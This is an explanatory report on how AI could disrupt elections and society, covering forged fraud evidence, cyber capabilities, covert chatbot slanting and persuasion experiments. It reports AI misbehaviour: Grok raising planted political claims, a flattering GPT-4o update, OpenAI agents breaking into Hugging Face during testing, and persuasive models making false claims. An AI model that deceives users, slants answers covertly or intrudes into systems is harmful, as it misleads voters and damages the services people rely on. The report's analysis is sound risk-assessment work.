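Attackers can use this route too. Just after a false story appears, there may be no reliable reporting to contradict it, a gap known as a data void. In October 2026, chatbots from Google and Microsoft repeated a false accusation against a Texas Senate candidate the morning after a Russia-linked group published it in a fake video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who distrusts anonymous posts may trust the same claim from a chatbot.

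### Fabricated fraud and attacks on election offices

Someone who wants to discredit a correct result can ask a model to forge evidence of fraud. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa on tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of ballot stuffing and fake government documents. People could already make such forgeries with image editors, but it took skill and time. With a chatbot, a forger can respond within minutes to a real event, such as a broken voting machine in a particular town.

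The forgery must then spread and lead people to act. Getting an institution to act on a fake is the hardest step, because a court can ask where a picture came from and officials can recount paper ballots. Public belief is easier to influence, but people who want to believe in fraud may not need a good forgery. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) reports that an audit in Arizona's largest county found no evidence of fraud in the 2020 election, yet conspiracy theories have remained widespread in the state. These theories took hold before realistic AI forgeries were widely available. A new model may therefore add little risk among people already convinced of fraud, and more among people who have not made up their minds. Labels that record where an image came from can help the second group, although OpenAI's *Election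 information and safeguards in 2026* says that they are not a complete solution.

Criminals or foreign states could also use a model to attack election offices' computers. Recent progress in AI matters most directly here, because models have become very good at finding software flaws. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) responded to reports that Claude Mythos could find flaws that even the most experienced experts would miss. It called the threat heightened but not new, since officials had been preparing for such attacks. But officials warned in DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026) that smaller jurisdictions had fewer resources after cuts in federal help.

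How hard it is to attack an election depends on the attackers' goal. To change a result secretly, they would have to alter enough votes and then escape detection when officials check the count against the ballots. The newsletter tracker America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026) notes that American voters cast nearly every vote on paper and that every state audits its results. This plan is therefore most likely to fail when officials check the paper ballots. Attackers who only want to keep people from voting could damage the voter register, though paper copies and provisional ballots, which officials count after checking that the voter is eligible, limit the harm. Paper protects least against a loss of trust. If a county's results website shows false totals for an hour on election night, officials can prove afterwards that the count was right, but some people will remember the false totals.

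### Slanted answers from the company itself

The people who run a popular chatbot can affect every user at once by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. They don't need fake accounts or stolen passwords to do this, but their main difficulty is keeping the change secret.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours, and that one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, when a user asked why, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, but xAI soon confirmed that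 someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a specific response on a political topic.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got around its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, The Decoder (2025) noted. The new measures did not prevent another scandal in July, when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an expert said that changes to the chatbot appeared to have encouraged toxic content.

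People noticed Grok's slant in May quickly because its answers were off topic and public, so users could compare them. A company that slanted only its answers about candidates, in private chats, would be harder to catch. Velez and colleagues tested a similar approach with a chatbot that, for eight weeks, argued against users' views on a universal basic income only when the subject fitted the conversation. It shifted opinions about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did, partly because the subject came up in only about 3.4% of chats. Users still rated it as slightly more biased than an unmodified chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

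Raising politics more often would therefore help a company reach more voters but also make the slant easier to notice. Few conversations offer a natural opening to discuss elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do. Its participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. The researchers also changed only the prompt, whereas a company could train a slant into the model, which publishing the prompt would not reveal.

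Outsiders can look for both kinds of slant by regularly sending a chatbot the same political questions and comparing its answers over time and with those of its rivals. This check is important because a developer's own pre-release tests are run by the company under suspicion, and someone can change the prompt afterward. Outsiders may also find a slant that is already publicly known. Schneier wrote in *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* that Musk had shaped Grok "in his own ideological image". Users who know this can discount Grok's answers, as they might a partisan newspaper's, but others may take them as neutral.

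The table lists where each route is most likely to fail and which tests would show whether that weak link still holds.

| Route | Weakest link | Informative test |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign or foreign state runs persuasive conversations | Getting persuadable voters to start and continue a conversation | A field experiment that counts everyone invited, including those who never open the chat |
| AI-run accounts simulate public agreement | Reaching a real audience that is open to changing its mind | A trial of whether agents can run a campaign unaided on a simulated network, with separate studies of how many real users see such posts and what they then believe |
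| A chatbot gives wrong voting instructions | The voter acts on the mistake without noticing it | An audit of answers by state and language, followed by a study of whether people check them |
| A model helps fabricate evidence of fraud | Officials, courts or much of the public act on the fake | Attempts to obtain forgeries from the model, and an experiment on how they affect trust in a correct result |
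| A model helps attack election offices | For a changed count, paper ballots and audits; for disruption, the office's ability to recover | Attacks on copies of election systems, and drills in which officials restore service |
| The developer or operator slants answers | Keeping the slant hidden while raising politics often enough to matter | Repeated outside audits with identical questions, and a record of every prompt change |

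## Tracing the routes from a chatbot to wider social disruption

Assessors can trace the steps towards a banking panic or mass unemployment the same way they trace those towards a distorted election. The main difference is that an election has a date, so assessors know when the harm would have to happen. Outside elections, an attack on a power grid could do damage within minutes, while a decline in hiring could take years to hurt as many people. Developers test extensively for cyberattacks before releasing a model, but hardly at all for slower disruption.

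### Attacks on shared computer systems

Many organisations run the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. To cause widespread disruption, attackers have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, break into enough important systems and do serious damage before defenders respond. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

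AI models have quickly improved at the first two steps. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for another OpenAI model that November. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cited a case in which attackers had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. According to the report, no model was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish, partly because models lost track of long operations. By that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test.

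On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High, one level below.

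After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. In a test on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Against another well-protected browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

OpenAI responded to these results and the Hugging Face break-in by pausing part of its training for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company restarted that run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden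 help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. Because about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own training, OpenAI also uses automatic filters and investigates suspicious accounts.

Whether such abilities lead to widespread disruption depends largely on how fast defenders can repair their systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare. The companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of them sell AI and security services, so they may profit from the urgency, but Astra's results support the warning. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they must then repair every affected system, because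 an attacker needs only one that they have missed.

### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption keeps messages secret, and digital signatures prove who sent them. Both rely largely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. For example, it is quick to multiply two huge prime numbers but slow to work out the original two from the result. A weakness in the mathematics affects every product that uses the method, so organisations may have to replace the method itself, whereas a programming mistake usually affects one product, which its maker can patch.

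On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses of this kind. Their researchers had separately found them in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer cryptographic methods that the US standards agency chose to withstand future quantum computers.

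Outsiders have little basis for judging the danger, because the companies did not name the affected methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, but they could both be right if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit quickly.

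To cause harm, someone else would have to discover the weaknesses, turn them into a practical attack and use it before organisations change their encryption. Withholding the methods delays the discovery, but probably not for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Someone can also record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes available, even if organisations have changed their encryption by then.

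The speed of replacement therefore matters most. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Hospitals and local governments have smaller budgets and older equipment, so they will probably take longer.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported similar discoveries in July. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used form of encryption. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, thought that AI could not have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was already moving to new methods. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard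 problems those methods rely on. The December findings strengthen his argument for replacing older methods but leave less time to do it.

The case is good evidence for testing before release, since it warned defenders before the public had access to the models. It also shows why testers need to look beyond published thresholds. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level mentions exploits and attacks on protected targets, but not new mathematics.

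### The outages of November 2026

A few weeks earlier, a series of technology failures had led many people to suspect AI. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) described the main failures.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
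| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' payments, which arrived late | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Its App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance, during which systems did not restart properly after security patches |

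The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. An anonymous source said an attack had breached an unclassified CIA system, but this was a separate incident.

Large organisations have outages regularly, and reporters pay more attention to each new one once a cluster has become news. Without knowing how many serious outages occur in a normal week, nobody can infer from the timing alone that several failures in one week share a cause.

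AI may still have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to come back up after this patching. If so, a model contributed to the outage by helping defenders. Testing the model before release could show that it finds flaws, but not how many organisations would break their own systems while installing the fixes.

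Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, found it frightening that the outages were not attacks. This worry is reasonable, because if routine updates can ground a country's flights or delay payments at a major bank, a capable attacker could presumably do more.

### Sudden panics

A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If it can raise 15% of its deposits within a day and customers try to withdraw 20%, it runs out of cash, even if its loans are sound. Customers who expect others to withdraw their money therefore have good reason to go first, so a false report that the bank is failing can cause it to fail.

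A bank run can happen within hours, because people can move money by phone. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. AI did not start that run, which came after the bank truthfully announced a large loss. But a chatbot could help someone invent such news, with forged documents and hundreds of differently worded posts from supposed customers. The false news would be most effective during a real fault, such as the delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, when customers could see that something was wrong.

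Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the November outages led to panic buying. This is evidence that technical failures can alarm people enough to change what they do, but not that AI-written rumours can start a bank run. A rumour would have to reach enough large depositors and persuade them before the bank could answer it. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most households have little reason to run. Companies with much larger balances have more reason to, and a few of them can empty a bank faster than thousands of ordinary savers.

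No major developer has published a capability threshold for causing a panic. Google's framework and the European code define harmful manipulation in ways that could include a panic, but Google's threshold concerns how far a model changes beliefs and behaviour in conversation. In a bank run, people react mainly to what they think others will do, so an experiment that tests one participant at a time could miss the effect. A more informative test would put many participants in a simulated market, show some of them a false report, and measure how far withdrawals spread.

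### Doubt about genuine evidence

Convincing fakes also make real recordings less useful as evidence. If 1 in 100 damaging recordings online is fake and viewers can't tell which, they can be 99% confident that any one of them is real. If fakes become as common as real recordings, viewers who reason correctly will be only 50% confident in any recording, including those nobody has altered. A witness who films a real crime would then find it much harder to prove with the recording.

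People in power can take advantage of this by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably made by AI, although the White House had already explained that it showed a contractor at work. That incident was trivial, but officials could use the same excuse to dismiss a recording of a bribe or a massacre.

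A single denial takes seconds, but a general loss of trust would probably take years. The evidence for a society-wide effect is much weaker than the evidence for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI can degrade the information people use to form beliefs. However, they call it highly speculative that such effects on individuals will add up to wider social harm, and say that researchers lack methods to measure it. People can also trust AI too much, so the same person may accept a chatbot's false answer and reject a genuine video. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort.

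Safety frameworks do not test for this loss of trust. A developer can check whether its model refuses to forge a document, but the damage depends on how many fakes people encounter from all sources, including models made by other companies. Courts and newspapers can reduce the damage by checking where a recording came from and whether witnesses support it, but most people who see a clip on their phones will not make those checks.

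### Lost jobs and missing hires

A capable model leads to job losses only if employers adopt it, reorganise work around it and then decide to employ fewer people. They may instead produce more with the same staff. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, but many people in those jobs may keep them and work faster.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for early signs of such losses in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. In the August 2026 revision, with data up to June, the gap was 19%.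 The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, which makes the change easy to miss. For example, a company with 1,000 young employees, 30% of whom leave each year, has to hire 300 a year to keep that number steady. If it hires 240 a year instead, it has 940 young employees after one year and 898 after two, without dismissing anyone. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, similarly found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster.

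It is less clear whether AI caused the fall in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap narrows when they account for education, and some of it predates generative AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that vacancies for junior and senior staff in highly exposed occupations had fallen at a similar rate since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among early-career workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study linking the adoption of Copilot, an AI assistant, to more hiring of junior software engineers.

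There has also been no wave of graduate unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined American data for June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment rate had not jumped from earlier summers or risen significantly relative to that of older graduates. The result was similar when the count included people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed. In October, an analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

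These results are compatible because slower hiring in some occupations can hurt the people who wanted those jobs without raising overall unemployment much, especially if they find other work or stay in education. But the results provide little evidence that AI had caused mass job losses by late 2026. They are also a poor guide to the effects of more capable models once employers have had time to adopt them.

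None of the major safety frameworks has a threshold for job losses. Researchers test models on tasks from real occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one such test in which AI matched or outperformed up to 47% of industry professionals. Bengio and colleagues caution that these scores may not reliably predict changes in employment or wages, though they can indicate which occupations to watch.

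### Dependence on the same few models

Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI system to sort emergency patients, and each system fails on 1% of days for unrelated reasons. The ten systems will almost never all fail on the same day. If the hospitals all use the same model, and it fails just as often, they will all fail together on three or four days a year. The average number of failures is the same, but on those days no hospital nearby can take the patients.

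A shared bias works in a similar way. If one employer's software unfairly rejects a certain type of applicant, those applicants can apply elsewhere, but they may be rejected everywhere if every employer screens with the same model. Each employer would see only its own decisions, so the pattern could be hard to notice.

A company can update a model for all its users at once, so faults can spread immediately. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar failure in a study where researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests.

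Dependence on AI grows more slowly and makes a failure harder to cope with. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after AI support was introduced. If the same happened at many hospitals and the model they shared then failed, their doctors would be less prepared to take over than before. One study can't show that this is happening across medicine, but hospitals can measure how well their doctors detect tumours without AI.

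Developers test whether their own models are reliable, but no major framework sets a threshold for how many essential services may depend on one model. Such a threshold would be hard to apply before release, when nobody knows who will use the model or for what. Regulators and large customers are better placed to find out which services share a supplier and to hold drills in which staff work without the model.

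### Why tests before release suit sudden harms

A pre-release test measures what one model can do when given a task. For cyberattacks, that is much of what an assessor needs to know, because a small group with access to the model may be enough to cause the harm, and it could happen too quickly for governments to respond. The developer can also act on the result by withholding the model or its most dangerous functions, as OpenAI did with Astra, although this works only until a rival releases something similar.

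For jobs, the same test leaves out most of what determines the harm, including how many employers adopt AI, how customers respond to cheaper products, and what governments do for people who lose work. The same chatbots are available in Denmark and the United States, but the main studies of young workers reached different conclusions. Their methods may explain some of the difference, since the Danish researchers measured whether workplaces had adopted AI, while the American study measured which occupations AI could affect. But countries also differ in how they train young people and protect jobs, which a developer can't measure by testing a model.

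Harm can also build up over many releases even if no single release appears to do much. Suppose each new model leads employers to hire 2% fewer junior staff than they did after the previous one. No assessor would call a 2% change a severe disruption, but after 12 releases employers would be hiring about 22% fewer (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would miss this cumulative fall. If several companies took turns releasing the models, none of them would be responsible for most of it.

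Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of models in seven areas, including cyberattacks and persuasion but not jobs or dependence. The researchers rated the danger in every area except collusion, where several AI agents work together to commit fraud. They said collusion is a systemic risk, which they could not assess by looking only at a model's capabilities.

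The European code names four systemic risks, but it also requires signatories to consider whether a model poses others, which could include damage to the economy or to essential services. To assess such damage, a developer would need evidence from outside the laboratory, such as payroll records and figures on which industries use its model, and much of this evidence exists only after release.

### Who should deal with gradual harms

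Some researchers think that gradual harms are the greater danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an argument that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to oversee it, which would make institutions less accountable. Many small losses like this across the economy and politics could together cause a much larger breakdown. They are also harder to notice than a cyberattack, which prompts people to act. For example, nobody may notice when a hospital becomes unable to manage without its AI model. Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

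The main objection is that slow change gives people time to adapt. Earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for the workers they displaced, but in the longer term wages rose strongly for many. This is only partly reassuring, because AI is spreading quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. A change that takes five years is slow compared with a cyberattack, but fast for a student halfway through a degree or a parliament trying to redesign unemployment insurance.

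Others argue that governments should deal with gradual harms, because only they can raise taxes to support displaced workers or require hospitals to keep a backup system. A company that withheld a useful model to protect jobs would be making economic policy for people who never elected it, and employers could buy a rival's model anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument about persuasion, saying that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

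This is a good reason not to base a company's release decision on a forecast of national unemployment, but a weaker reason for the company to ignore the subject, because governments need information that developers hold. A labour ministry can count how many young accountants find work, but only the developers know how quickly accounting firms are handing tasks to their models. If developers published this data regularly, governments could start helping the affected workers before the effect appeared in unemployment statistics.

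## Measuring how much a conversation changes opinions

Most of what assessors know about AI persuasion comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot and report their opinions before and after. In the largest study, a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinions on a policy by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale. Later experiments found that chatbots changed more minds than campaign advertisements or champion debaters did, but most of the effect faded within months. Changing a chatbot's instructions could also alter the result more than switching to another company's model.

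### Designing the test

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers began with ten policy positions from opinion polls that had moderate support, because a chatbot cannot win over people who already agree. They then added 697 more, many drafted by GPT-4o and reviewed by hand. Testing many issues is useful because results from only one or two may reflect those issues more than the model.

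Participants first rate how far they agree with the position, from 0 to 100. Researchers use this rating to measure how much each person's opinion changes and to identify who started out opposed. But giving the rating also makes participants aware of what the study is about, so some may later give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, but would move those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. A result for opponents alone therefore looks much more alarming than one for all participants.

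A computer randomly assigns each person to a persuasive chat or a comparison group, and the measured effect depends on what the comparison group does. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation, but by only 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The first figure estimates the whole effect of the chat, but the second is more useful to an assessor who expects voters to read AI-written propaganda anyway, because it measures what the conversation adds.

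During the chat, the model argues for a position the researchers chose. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Some people leave before giving a second rating, and if the chatbot annoyed them, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In these experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% dropped out. If 35 of 1,000 people leave and the other 965 move 10 points on average, counting the missing 35 as unmoved lowers the average only to 9.65. Hackenburg and colleagues made this kind of correction, and their main results held.

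Participants usually give the second rating straight after the chat. An average of these ratings can hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found such differences by asking participants for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinions, while the others shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partly back.

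Researchers can also check what the chatbot told people. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI models to find and check 466,769 factual claims, and the results closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Researchers can also ask participants for their opinions again later to see whether the change lasts. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

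Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a model will be safe just because it is no bigger than the last one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Their best method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. Persuasion training raised the effect by up to 51%. This method raised the effect of a small version of Llama, a model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making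 it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average.

This result means that a developer's own safeguards provide less protection. A group with little money could train a small open model to persuade about as well as a commercial one, and no company could close the group's account.

The instructions given to the model also made a large difference. The researchers tried eight, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversations about personal experience.

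In these experiments, giving the model personal information added only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each voter. But the information included little more than a participant's age, gender, politics and stated reasons for an opinion. A company with years of a user's private conversations would have far more information, and we can't tell from this study how much that would help.

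### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

The facts instruction worked largely because it made the models produce more claims that a fact-checker could test, whether true or false. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six to seven, were inaccurate.

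The falsehoods do not seem to be what changed people's minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Some of the loss of accuracy is also avoidable. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate by about 5 percentage points and barely changed how persuasive they were.

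People are poor at noticing a persuader's false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from accurate ones. Making a model more truthful would therefore protect voters from being misled, but would probably not make it much less persuasive.

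### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Views about candidates may be harder to change than views about policies, because voters have often known the candidates for years. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025) by randomly assigning people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the 2024 American race, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because few Americans were still undecided about Donald Trump.

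As in the British experiments, the models persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of them false. In all three countries, models supporting candidates on the right made more false claims. Measuring only a model's average accuracy would miss this difference, and one side's audience could be misled more than the other's.

Lin and colleagues reported larger effects than earlier studies had found for political advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that comparisons across studies with different people and methods are weak, so they tested chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment. In August 2025, they recruited 12,988 Americans to consider either a higher minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally. On tuition, talking to a chatbot raised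 the share of supporters by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video.

The video lasted a minute at most, and the typical chat had seven exchanges, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer. A campaign would still care about the total effect if voters were willing to spend that time. A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so Chen and colleagues used an earlier study to estimate that it would have shifted 6% of people, compared with 14% for the chatbots.

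These percentages are not comparable with the points in the British experiments. Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up on the chatbot's side. They therefore counted someone who moved from neutral to slightly in favour but not someone who moved from strongly opposed to neutral, even though the second person would have moved further on a 100-point scale.

### Comparing four developers' models

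Chen and colleagues repeated the test in November 2025 with 6,157 people. They used newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and kept Grok 4 from the first test. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Told simply to persuade | Told to use facts | Both combined |
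|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude had the largest combined effect and Grok the smallest. An earlier Claude model had also come first in August. But GPT-5 came first with the simple instruction and last with the instruction to use facts. A tester who tried only the second instruction would have estimated GPT-5's effect at about half of what it could achieve. This supports OpenAI's rule of treating any single measurement of ability as a lower bound.

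The ranking is also uncertain, because effects varied so much between issues that the margin of error on Claude's combined result is about 10 points either way. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise. On that issue, Claude led Grok by 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points, but its 2-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

These results conflict with the British finding that facts persuade best. Chen and colleagues found no clear link between the chatbots' use of named sources and numbers and larger shifts in opinion. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link. However, a chatbot may suggest actions mainly to people it has already persuaded, so the suggestion may not be what changed their minds. The safest conclusion is that the best tactics differ between models, so testers need to try several tactics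 on each model.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

A chatbot that persuades better than an advertisement might still do worse than a skilled person. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. Those in the comparison group discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot.

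| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then coached 43 of them for another eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had been persuasive, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points in this second round.

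The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

This finding is only partly reassuring. A chatbot on a campaign's website can write at full speed because visitors know it is an AI. An AI account that poses as an ordinary voter would have to slow down to be believable, and would then lose its lead over a champion debater. But it would still be about as persuasive as one, and an operator could run thousands of copies. The test may have exaggerated the lead, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, as a campaign worker normally could.

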